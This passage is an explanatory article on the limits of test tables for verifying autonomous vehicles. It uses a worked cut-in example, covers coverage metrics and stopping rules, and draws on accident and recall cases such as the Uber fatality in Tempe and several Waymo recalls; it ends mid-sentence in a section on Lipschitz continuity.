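# The limits of test tables in verifying and validating autonomous systems

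## What a test table is and what it is used to claim

A test table is a fixed list of test cases for a system, with a rule for deciding whether the system passed. Each row is one case and gives a single value for every parameter (a quantity that describes the test situation). In a table for a self-driving car, one row might specify a gap of 20 m to another car and a speed difference of 10 m/s. Developers use test tables for self-driving cars, aircraft collision avoidance and software agents because nobody can test every situation these systems will meet.

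Developers mostly use a test table to draw conclusions about situations they did not test. When a car avoids a collision in a dozen chosen situations, for example, they usually want to conclude that the system is safe. That claim is much stronger than "the rows passed", and the table does not state the assumptions needed to infer it from the test results.

### Verification, validation and conditions of use

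Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it is fit for its purpose, which the specification may have described badly. RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy*, a teaching text, mentions a car designed to give up control a millisecond before an accident. That car could pass every verification test, since each crash would happen just outside the conditions it was designed for, but no buyer would consider it fit for purpose.

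Those conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. Its examples of what an ODD specifies include geography, time of day, traffic, speed range and weather. An ODD covers what may occur, but not how often. The frequency of each situation in real use is called the operational profile. Two cars with the same ODD can have very different operational profiles if one is driven in commuter traffic and the other on a nearly empty motorway.

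### From a sentence to a row

A tester has to turn a phrase such as "a car cuts in" into numbers that a simulator can run. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, divide this process into three levels of scenario, which much of the field has since adopted. Their example is a car following a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A functional scenario describes the situation in words like these, which experts can discuss in a hazard analysis. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges: a lane width, a curve radius, a position along the lane for each vehicle, and the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's, which expresses "following". A concrete scenario gives every parameter one fixed value, and a tester can run a scenario only at this level.

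The levels exist because different people need incompatible descriptions of a scenario. Safety experts need natural language, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of values, and testers need fixed values so that they can reproduce a run.

The operational design domain (ODD) is also described in both words and parameters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 literature review, calls misalignment between the two descriptions a major source of gaps in specifications. For example, if the verbal description includes "rain" but the parameters include only a rainfall rate, the parameters omit spray from a truck, which the verbal description covers.

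A logical scenario can also include probability distributions for its parameters, which is one way to write down an operational profile. Recorded driving can supply the data. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers identify concrete scenarios in a recorded motorway drive and assign each to the logical scenario whose ranges it fits. Counting them gives frequencies, at least for the roads and hours recorded.

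A test table's author creates it when turning a logical scenario into concrete ones. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a collection of highway scenarios, points out that one logical scenario can give rise to infinitely many concrete ones, because a continuous range holds infinitely many values. The author keeps a few of these values and drops the rest, which is called discretisation. The step size is the distance between neighbouring values of one parameter, and a cell is the block of parameter combinations that one row represents.

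A row can allow more than one course of events. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, observe that the original definition leaves open whether a concrete scenario is a set of starting conditions or a complete course of events. For testing, it has to be the starting conditions, because the system's own reaction is what is being tested. These conditions lead to a unique course of events only if every vehicle involved behaves deterministically. Otherwise, one run of a row is only a sample of what can happen.

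### Deciding what counts as a pass

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) defines a test case as a concrete scenario with pass/fail criteria, following the automotive safety standard ISO/PAS 21448. The oracle is the rule or procedure that applies those criteria.

Testers often judge a car by a stricter oracle than the obvious one, "no collision". *SimFusion* (2026), which presents a tool that searches for failures of driving software in simulation, counts a cut-in test as failed when the time to collision drops below 0.5 s. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their course and speed. For another driving system, the paper counts a test as failed if a distance falls under 0.5 m or the car ends more than 2 m from its goal. Such quantities are safety margins, numbers measured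 in a test that show how far the system was from failing.

Some collisions are unavoidable, so an oracle must also account for what a sound vehicle could have done. That depends on the driving model used. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares four. One, derived from Regulation No. 157, brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s. Another, the regulation's "careful and competent" human driver, first releases the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 m/s², and then brakes with increasing force up to 7.59 m/s². A third brakes only gently. In a borderline row of the test table, the collision can be avoidable under one model and unavoidable under another.

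### Why engineers and regulators like tables

A row's values are fixed, so a team can rerun it after a software change and attribute a different result to the software, provided the simulator or track behaves the same way both times. An auditor can ask for the log of each run. Under the United Nations regulation, the approval authority chooses the test parameters and must record them so that others can trace and repeat the setup.

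Tables also make products comparable, which matters when countries accept one another's approvals. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, one of the two treaties involved, dating from 1958, lets manufacturers produce an automated vehicle in one member country and sell it in the others without further controls. A buyer in one country then relies on tests that an authority in another accepted.

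Regulators do not treat passing a test table as sufficient. Regulation No. 157 describes its track tests as a minimum set and requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safe control for untested conditions in a separate audit. The 2026 rules give fixed tests even less weight. A March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, in-service monitoring and the safety case (the manufacturer's structured argument that the system is safe) than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A table can still serve as evidence in a safety case, but a manufacturer that chooses the rows has to defend that choice as well as the results.

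### A car cuts in

Suppose an automated car is driving on a motorway when a slower car moves into its lane. Two parameters describe the situation. The gap g between the cars when the sideways movement becomes visible ranges from 10 to 60 m, and the speed difference d ranges from 0 to 15 m/s. The slower car keeps its speed. The automated car reacts after 1.0 s and then brakes at 6 m/s².

During the reaction time the gap shrinks by 1.0·d. Braking then removes the speed difference in d/6 seconds, and over that time the gap shrinks by a further d²/(2·6) = d²/12. So the car avoids a collision if

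g ≥ 1.0·d + d²/12.

Regulation No. 157 has a rule of the same form. It requires the system to avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds d/(2·6) + 0.35 s, and multiplying through by d turns this into g > 0.35·d + d²/12. The 0.35 s looks much more demanding than 1.0 s. However, the regulation measures the gap later, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking, and the rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s by then. Counted from first visibility, that makes 1.07 s at the minimum, close to the figure here. (The definition of the gap matters a lot. At d = 15 the car in this example needs 33.75 m. If a tester took g as the gap at the later moment, the regulation's formula would ask for only 24 m, and a collision at 30 m would count as a failure.)

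The table uses d = 5, 10 and 15 m/s and g = 10, 20, ..., 60 m, which gives 18 rows:

| Speed difference d | Gap needed | g = 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m | 50 m | 60 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s | 7.1 m | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 10 m/s | 18.3 m | unavoidable | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 15 m/s | 33.75 m | unavoidable | unavoidable | unavoidable | pass | pass | pass |

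Fourteen rows pass. In the other four, even a vehicle that reacts and brakes as specified cannot avoid the collision, so a crash there reveals no defect. The results also depend on the oracle. The same fourteen rows pass if *SimFusion*'s time-to-collision threshold of 0.5 s replaces "no collision", but with a threshold of 0.8 s the row at d = 10, g = 20 fails, because its time to collision falls to about 0.75 s during braking.

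The car could have a hidden defect that lengthens its reaction time to 1.8 s when it switches from one sensor to another, which it does at gaps from 22 m up to 25 m. At d = 10, it then needs 18 + 8.3 = 26.3 m, more than any gap in that range. Starting from a gap of 24 m, it hits the slower car at a speed difference of 5.3 m/s (19 km/h). Starting from 20 m or 30 m, it stops closing in time, as a car without the defect would.

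A system's failure region is the set of parameter combinations on which it fails. The defect adds a thin slanted strip to this region. At a gap of 24 m, for example, the defect causes a crash that a sound car would avoid at speed differences from about 9.3 to 12 m/s. The strip takes up about 1% of the rectangle spanned by the ranges of gap and speed difference, and no row of the test table lies in it.

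The problem does not show up in the usual coverage figures. Cell coverage, the share of cells in which at least one test has run, is 100%. The t-way coverage for t = 2, the share of value combinations of any two parameters that appear in at least one row, is also 100%.

Some testers define the failure region on the rows alone. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tests a driving controller on a grid with six dimensions, including four kinds of weather and four waiting times before the manoeuvre starts. It defines the failure region as the set of grid points at which the controller fails. The advantage is that running every grid point once determines the region completely. For the cut-in table, however, this definition would exclude the strip.

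### Five inferences

All 18 rows give the same results as they would for a sound car. To conclude from them that "the system is safe", a reader has to make five inferences, which the later sections examine one by one.

1. The parameters are the right ones. Either nothing besides g and d affects the outcome, or everything else stayed at values typical of real use. The parameters that Regulation No. 157 lists for critical traffic scenarios also include lane width, gradient, road condition, lighting, weather and the other car's sideways speed. Road condition alone can overturn a row: on a surface that halves the braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 26.7 m at d = 10, and the pass at 20 m becomes a crash.

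2. The values are close enough together. A band of gaps 3 m wide fits easily between tests 10 m apart. Neurohr and colleagues accepted in 2020 that any discretisation leaves holes in which safety violations may go undiscovered, while a very fine one produces many redundant tests.

3. Each row is a fair stand-in for its cell. If a row represents the combinations nearest to it, the row at d = 10, g = 20 covers gaps from 15 to 25 m and speed differences from 7.5 to 12.5 m/s. The whole strip lies inside that one cell, and the row passes. RoboticLab explains why the inference is tempting: physical systems are often monotonic, so that if a car can brake in time from one speed, it can do so from every lower speed. Software has no such built-in regularity. The defective car passes at 20 m, crashes at 24 m and passes again at 30 m.

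4. The tests reflect real exposure. Fourteen passes out of 18 is 78%, but that percentage depends on which rows the author chose and has no bearing on how often the car will crash. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. A table measures the microscopic kind. If real cut-ins spread evenly over the rectangle, the defect would cause a crash in about 1% of them. If drivers tend to cut in at about 24 m and 10 m/s slower, it would cause far more.

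5. The simulator and the oracle are right. A simulator that models one ideal sensor has no handover in it, so the car would pass there even at 24 m. Regulation No. 157 asks manufacturers who use simulation to show how its results correlate with physical tests, and does not let it replace the required track and road tests. The 2026 rules likewise require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet strict credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reports.

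Neurohr and colleagues (2020) give a finer breakdown, listing sixteen considerations that need evidence before scenario-based testing can support the approval of a vehicle. Several closely match the inferences above, including that discretisation does not eliminate valuable test cases, that any assumption of smooth behaviour is supported, and that the simulation models are valid. The list is not meant to be exhaustive.

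The inferences need different kinds of evidence, and it is easy to spend the whole test budget on one of them. On a test track, extra rows along g and d would eventually expose the sensor handover. They would not make up for a missing friction parameter, and in a simulator that does not model the handover, even a million more rows would pass.

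## Choosing the parameters and finding the missing ones

Suppose the hidden defect in the cut-in example also depends on rain, so that the car reacts slowly at gaps of 22 to 25 m only when water on the sensors disturbs the handover between them. The rain is light, so the car still brakes at 6 m/s². The tester runs every row of the table in dry conditions and therefore never triggers the defect.

Adding rows can fix steps that are too coarse, but it can't make up for a missing parameter. Steps of 1 m in the gap and 1 m/s in the speed difference give 51 × 16 = 816 rows, eight of which would expose the original defect. With the rain-dependent defect, all eight pass in the dry, and steps of 1 cm would not change that. Rain adds a third dimension to the space of possible situations, and every row lies on the slice where rain is zero, entirely outside the failure region.

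Repeating the original 18 rows in rain would not reveal the defect either, because the sensor handover happens at neither 20 m nor 30 m. A tester who compared the two sets of results would see no difference and might drop rain as irrelevant. The defect shows up only if the tester adds rain and also tests the gap in finer steps.

A parameter that nobody listed still has a value in every run. On a test track, the conditions that day determine the value, so a campaign lasting several months may include rain by accident. In a simulator, the parameter stays at its default until someone changes it.

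### Asking experts

Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong and trace the causes. One common form is a fault tree, which breaks an accident down into causes such as "obstacle not detected" or "braking fails". In the cut-in example, an engineer who knew the sensors might well put "handover disturbed by rain" under "obstacle detected too late".

Fault trees work less well for situations that nobody considered when writing the specification. *How to write AV scenarios (and some notes about Pegasus)*, a blog post by the test software company Foretellix, calls the resulting errors "spec bugs". Its example is a car approaching a traffic light that is turning yellow, with another car close behind. The obvious parameters are speeds, distances and the timing of the light. A less obvious possibility is that the front cameras fail just before the junction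 and the car has to rely on lidar (a laser distance sensor), which cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

Foretellix suggests mixing scenarios, for example by running the yellow light together with a sensor failure, instead of testing each in isolation. The post has no data on how many extra failures this finds, and the company has a commercial interest in the method. Mixing does vary quantities that would have been fixed in a single scenario, but it cannot add a condition that appears in none of the scenarios.

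### Six layers of the environment

A checklist makes it harder to forget a whole class of parameters. The best-known one for driving comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated motorway driving. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) refined it and extended it to cities. The last column of the table below applies it to the cut-in.

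| Layer | Examples of contents | Possible cut-in parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | lanes, markings, permanent signs | lane width, curve radius |
| 2. Roadside structures | buildings, vegetation, guardrails | guardrail next to the lane |
| 3. Temporary modifications | roadwork signs, covered markings | temporary lane markings |
| 4. Dynamic objects | vehicles, pedestrians, animals | gap, speed difference, vehicle type |
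| 5. Environmental conditions | lighting, precipitation, wet or icy road | rain |
| 6. Digital information | traffic light states, radio messages between vehicles | warning sent by the other car |

Both parameters of the cut-in table belong to layer 4. The other five layers are fixed at values that the author never wrote down.

Not every table needs all six. The 2023 survey *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* notes that some test cases can do without weather or road friction. Scholtes and colleagues explain that roadside structures and weather are needed to test software that interprets sensor data, but not software that only plans the car's motion. A team could therefore reasonably leave rain out of a table for testing the planner, but would be wrong to use that table to judge the whole car.

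The model also deliberately leaves out the system under test, because Scholtes and colleagues want a description of the environment that does not depend on it. They leave machine perception to future work. The sensor handover at 22 to 25 m is a property of the car, so it does not belong in any layer. A tester who does not know the car's design could work through all six layers, add rain, and still have no reason to test distances between 20 and 30 m.

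### Learning from accidents

Accident reports can supply parameters that experts missed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

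The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the class changed it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore predicted for most of the approach that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. The investigators found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 s before impact and then, as designed, delayed braking for another second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

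The car had enough distance to stop. It was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 s beforehand, and within the software's limits (braking of at most 7 m/s², built up at 5 m/s³) it could have stopped in about 42 m. The software could have passed every test in a table of pedestrians at crosswalks, whatever their distance and walking speed.

Adding "away from a crosswalk" might not have been enough either. According to NTSB, the software could predict a crossing there if it classified someone as a pedestrian continuously. The failure may have needed both the location and something that unsettled the classification, such as the bicycle. (The board gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and named Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.)

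A more recent case also involved a combination, in this instance flooding on a higher-speed road. On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The filing describes the defect as specific to higher-speed roads, so a test table that included floods only on slow streets could have missed it. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's tests had this gap.

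As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Narrowing the domain is a legitimate alternative to adding rows to the test table, provided the operator can tell in time that an excluded condition is approaching.

Sometimes the missing parameter is a sequence of events. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 Waymo announced a recall over junctions where police direct traffic by hand, following a collision. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer told it to, then rolled forward into another vehicle after cross-traffic hid the officer from view. A car could pass tests with the officer visible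 throughout and with the officer hidden throughout, yet still crash when the officer disappears from view during the run, as happened here.

Adding the situation from one accident to a test table does not guarantee that the system will handle similar situations safely. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 systems because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software had classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo had already updated every car by the time of the recall. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo says it has received no citations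 since March 2026.

### Collecting scenarios from recorded driving

Recorded traffic contains situations that nobody thought to list, and it can be collected without waiting for an accident. However, it is hard to know whether a collection of recordings is good enough. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose several measures of this and try them on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the car under test and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, including 2,992 cut-ins.

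Their first measure uses tags, which are labels such as "truck" or "slower vehicle". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L, then

coverage(n) = sum of min(n, N(L, C)) over all pairs / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

The measure reaches 100% when every pair of tag and category occurs at least n times. The 18 tags and ten categories make 180 pairs. Coverage was 100% for n = 10 and fell below that for larger n because some pairs are rare. For example, only 12 of the scenarios in which the car changed lane ahead of another vehicle also had a neighbouring vehicle changing lane to the right.

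A second measure, the share of recorded time that falls within at least one scenario, was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no surrounding vehicle matched any of the ten descriptions. Adding a "no leading vehicle" category would have raised the share to 100%.

That jump shows how much the percentage depends on the categories. de Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would also cover all of the time while describing almost nothing of what happened. False detections can raise the score too. None of the measures accounts for what is missing from the recording itself. The 18 tags describe the type, position, speed and manoeuvres of vehicles but not the weather, so tag coverage in the cut-in example could be perfect even if the data included no rain.

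Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, try to depend less on such lists. They represent a traffic scene as a graph, with vehicles as nodes and relations such as "follows" or "is in a neighbouring lane" as edges. A program looks for known patterns in the graph and calculates what share of the nodes they cover. The vehicles left over point to arrangements that nobody has described. This method handles any number of vehicles, which a fixed list of parameters does badly. But someone would have to suspect that weather mattered before adding it as an attribute. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) reported a similar gap in the field, with no known approach that helped to identify new safety-relevant factors.

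### When to stop collecting

Developers could collect scenarios forever, so they need a stopping rule. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) bases one on the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many random stickers someone must buy to complete an album. Here the stickers are scenario types.

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each type occurs.
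2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen yet, with an assumed probability p, and scale the other probabilities down so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has come up. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the number S by which the collection was complete in, say, 95% of the simulations.
5. If the real collection is larger than S and no new type has turned up, stop.

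If p = 0.001, or one scenario in a thousand, the chance that S independent scenarios all miss the imaginary type is 0.999^S, which falls below 5% at S = 2,995. The simulations by Hauer and colleagues gave 2,991 for a motorway with 15 known types, and 3,001 with 45. The number of known types hardly matters as long as the imaginary type is far rarer than the others. If some known types are also very rare, S rises sharply. An invented city distribution with types whose probabilities were as low as 0.0001 needed about 46,000 scenarios.

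The method's weak point is that nobody knows p. Hauer and colleagues' 45-type motorway example, with 50,000 scenarios collected, passes at 99% if p is 0.0001, because S is then 46,561. If p is 0.00001, S is 512,982, and collection would have to go on about ten times as long. The 99% is the chance that a type with probability p would have appeared by now if it existed, not the chance that no such type exists.

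The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the kinds of roads where the system will operate. As the paper notes, more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains.

Good–Turing estimation, an older statistical method, avoids guessing p. It estimates the probability that the next scenario will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of scenarios seen. If 25 types appeared once among 50,000 scenarios, the estimate is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to situations seen fewer than a chosen number of times.

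Experiments by Pal and colleagues on body-worn motion sensors and hospital records show the effect of adding parameters. Dividing 1,533 short recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, so the share of thinly covered states grew. With finer divisions, about 95% of the probability lay in states seen fewer than five times. That figure partly reflects how finely they divided the data, but driving data thin out in the same way. The 2,992 highD cut-ins would average 166 for each of the 18 cells of the cut-in table. Adding five parameters with two values each would reduce the average to about five per cell.

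Neither method fixes the problem of the missing parameter, because both count types that somebody has defined. A cut-in at 24 m in the rain would be counted as one more cut-in among thousands. The recording would also look normal, because the human driver behind did not have the defect. Hauer and colleagues concede that one of their own examples cannot reveal new types, because it uses real data that earlier researchers had sorted into six types defined by hand.

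### Dependent parameters and impossible combinations

Once the parameters are chosen, the test author has to decide how they vary together. Suppose 10% of cut-ins happen in rain and 1% fall in the strip of gaps and speed differences where the defect causes a crash if it is raining. If the two are independent, the car crashes in 0.1% of cut-ins. But drivers may leave different gaps when it rains. If 4% of rainy cut-ins and about 0.67% of dry ones fall in the strip, both overall percentages stay the same, but the crash rate is 0.4%, four times as high. The crash rate therefore can't be calculated from separate statistics for each parameter.

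Merging related parameters can hide a failure. For example, a tester might vary only the time to collision, which combines gap and speed difference. At 2.4 s, the defective car in the rain crashes with a gap of 24 m and a speed difference of 10 m/s. It passes with 12 m and 5 m/s, and also with 36 m and 15 m/s, so a single row for 2.4 s would probably pass.

Other combinations are impossible. If the cut-in table also includes the automated car's own speed, at 10, 20 or 30 m/s, it has 54 rows. At 10 m/s, a speed difference of 15 m/s would require the other car to drive backwards, and a difference of 10 m/s would require it to be stationary, so it could not change lane. Deleting these 12 rows saves effort and avoids meaningless results.

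One of the deletions also removes cases that can occur, though. The rows with a difference of 10 m/s stand for everything from 7.5 to 12.5 m/s. The exact combination they specify is impossible, but a car leaving a queue at 1 m/s has a difference of 9 m/s, which is within that range. Deleted rows no longer count towards coverage, so running the remaining 42 gives 100% despite the loss.

Two other reasons for deleting a combination are weaker than they look. The first is that the combination is forbidden. People do cross roads illegally, as the woman in Tempe did. Scholtes and colleagues insist that a description of the environment should contain only what can be physically observed, and no norms, which would keep the jaywalker in. The second reason is that the combination never appears in the data. De Gelder and colleagues accept that some pairs of tag and category may stay nearly empty, for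 example because a cut-in is far less likely on a single-lane road. But a car could still pull out of a driveway there. A combination absent from all 2,992 highD cut-ins could still occur in one cut-in per thousand. If the cut-ins are treated as independent samples, a combination that common would be missing from a dataset of this size about 5% of the time.

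## Choosing the step size and counting the cases

The number of rows in a full test table is the product of the numbers of values per parameter. With n₁ values for one parameter, n₂ for the next and so on up to the k-th,

N = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ.

The cut-in table has 3 × 6 = 18 rows. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 rows, and ten such parameters give 10 billion. If a simulator takes one second per row, one computer finishes 100,000 rows in 28 hours and 10 billion in 317 years.

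A parameter with range R and step h has R/h + 1 values if the table includes both ends, so a range of 50 m in steps of 10 m gives six values. Halving the step of one parameter roughly doubles the number of cases, and halving the steps of all k parameters multiplies it by about 2ᵏ, which is 32 for five parameters and 1,024 for ten. Because testers can run only a limited number of cases, each parameter they add after reading an accident report leaves less room for small steps in the others.

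### Required and feasible numbers

Published case counts for realistic driving functions are very large. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) cites a calculation by the engineer Christian Amersbach that gave 10³¹ possible cases for one set of example scenarios, and his own reduction method still left 120 million. The paper also cites a count of 1.8 × 10³⁷ for an overtaking assistant. *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*, a set of slides by Weber, Frerichs and Eberle from the carmaker Opel, gives about 8 × 10²³ combinations for the cut-in alone, nearly as many as 24 parameters with ten values each would produce.

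Steimle and colleagues advise caution with such totals because they rest on many assumptions. With 24 parameters, halving every step would multiply the total by about 17 million, even with the same car and road. The figure of 10³¹ therefore depends mostly on the chosen step sizes, but it does show that nobody will ever run every combination.

Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, started from the distance an automated car would have to drive to demonstrate its safety statistically, rather than from a multiplication of values. In the Opel slides, this distance is about 6 billion km for an automated motorway function. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the method converts the distance into a number of scenarios by estimating the distance covered in an average scenario and making conservative assumptions about how much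 scenarios overlap and how often driving conditions repeat. For example, if a scenario covered half a kilometre and nothing overlapped or repeated, 6 billion km would correspond to 12 billion scenarios.

Amersbach and Winner then estimated how many scenarios developers could feasibly simulate, and the required number was about ten times larger. The estimate dates from 2019, and more computers could make up the difference. But as Betschinske and colleagues point out, the method specifies only how many scenarios to test, not which ones. A tester could reach the number with billions of easy cut-ins at a gap of 60 m.

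### The chance of hitting a failure region

Suppose a grid tests one parameter at steps of h, and an unknown failure region has width w, where w is no larger than h. If the whole grid is shifted by a random amount between 0 and h, any stretch of length h contains exactly one tested value, which is equally likely to be anywhere in that stretch. The chance that this value falls in the failure region is therefore w/h.

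If the region is a box and the tester shifts the grid independently along each parameter, the chances multiply:

P(hit) = (w₁/h₁) × (w₂/h₂) × … × (wₖ/hₖ).

A region half a step wide in every direction has a 50% chance of containing a grid point with one parameter, 25% with two, about 3% with five and 0.1% with ten. This chance equals the volume of the region divided by the volume of a grid cell, so the same calculation works for regions of other shapes if they are too small to contain two grid points at once.

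To be certain of hitting the region, the tester needs steps no larger than its width in every direction. If the region spans 5% of each parameter's range, the table needs about 20 values per parameter, which gives 3.2 million rows for five parameters and about 10¹³ for ten.

Real tables mostly use round numbers rather than starting at a random offset. The randomness in the formula represents the tester's ignorance of where the failure lies. The formula would be too optimistic if the software also switched its behaviour at round numbers and the failures lay between them.

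### Three gap steps for the cut-in

In the original cut-in defect, without the rain, the car reacts after 1.8 s instead of 1.0 s when the gap is at least 22 m but less than 25 m. The tester keeps the speed differences of 5, 10 and 15 m/s and uses smaller steps only for the gap.

| Gap step | Rows | Tested gaps in or next to the band | Rows that expose the defect | Chance that a randomly shifted grid has a gap in the band | Cell coverage |
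| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 18 | 20, 30 m | 0 | 30% | 100% |
| 5 m | 33 | 20, 25 m | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2.5 m | 63 | 20, 22.5, 25 m | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The 5 m step missed the defect by chance. If the table had started at 12 m instead of 10 m, it would have included a gap of 22 m, and the row at d = 10 would have ended in a crash. With the 2.5 m step, some gap always lies in the band, because the band is 3 m wide. Only the row with d = 10 and g = 22.5 exposes the defect.

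Even that success depends on the speed differences. In the band, only speed differences between about 8.7 and 12.3 m/s make the defective car crash where a sound car would not. If the table had used 2.5, 7.5 and 12.5 m/s, it would have missed the defect at every gap step, however small. At 7.5 m/s the slow reaction is still fast enough, and at 12.5 m/s even a sound car would crash. If the tester shifts the original 18-row grid randomly in both directions, the chance of finding the defect is the area of the strip (about 8 m × m/s) divided by the area of a cell (10 × 5 = 50 m × m/s), or 16%.

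Cell coverage is 100% in all three cases because each table defines its own cells, so a finer table has more rows but also correspondingly more cells. The figure becomes informative only if someone fixes the cells before looking at the tests. The 18-row table covers 29% of the finest table's 63 cells, and the 33-row table covers 52%. Betschinske and colleagues searched the literature for numerical thresholds for sufficient coverage and found none.

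### How testers choose the steps

Equal steps, the default, are easy to explain to an auditor and need no data, but they use as many rows for harmless values as for dangerous ones. An alternative is to place the values according to how often they occur in real traffic. Neurohr and colleagues call this more sophisticated than equal splitting, but note that it assumes frequent scenarios are also the relevant ones. Unlikely combinations can be critical too, and this method may leave them out.

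Boundary values are another common choice. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a minimum set of test scenarios to include, where feasible, the lower and upper boundary of every interval and any "safety-relevant kinks". A kink is a value at which the outcome starts to change differently. In the cut-in example, a tester who knew that the sensor handover begins at 22 m would find the defect by adding one row for that gap.

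Testers can also measure sensitivity by varying one parameter at a time, then give finer steps to the parameters that change the result most. Around d = 10, one extra metre of gap adds 1 m to the sound car's safety margin (the gap remaining when it stops closing in), while one extra m/s of speed difference removes about 2.7 m. This suggests refining the speed difference first. With steps of 2.5 m/s, the table would grow to 36 rows, but the tested gaps on either side of the band would still be 20 and 30 m, so no row would expose the defect. The sensitivity measurement misses the defect because it only reflects the tested points, where the car behaves normally.

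Physical reasoning can set the step size. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), divides the altitude difference between two aircraft into cells of 30 ft, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. This makes sense for geometry, since a much smaller difference hardly changes whether two airliners collide, but it is less convincing for software, which can switch its output at any altitude.

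Stefani and colleagues also propose making cells smaller where a parameter has more influence on safety. For the cut-in, this could mean testing gaps every 2 m from 10 to 40 m, where collisions are close, and every 10 m beyond that. The table would have 18 × 3 = 54 rows, fewer than the 63 of the uniform 2.5 m grid. Two of its rows (22 and 24 m at d = 10) would expose the defect. The tester has to know in advance where the risk is, although some methods refine the grid as results come in.

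None of these approaches has become a standard. In *Functional Decomposition Approach*, a dissertation on reducing the number of test cases, Amersbach (2020) found that the effort depends strongly on how testers discretise the parameters, but left how to discretise continuous ones to further research.

### What a pass with a margin can clear

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines coverage as the verified volume of the scenario space divided by its total volume. The total volume is the product of all the parameter ranges, multiplied by the number of combinations of any discrete parameters. For the cut-in rectangle, it is 50 × 15 = 750. Each row is a single point with no volume, so 18 passes, or even a million, would give 0% coverage. To get above 0%, the tester needs a rule that extends a pass to the points around it.

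The usual rule assumes that the safety margin cannot change too quickly. Write m(x) for the margin at a point x in the parameter space. The margin is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that, for any two points x and y,

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y).

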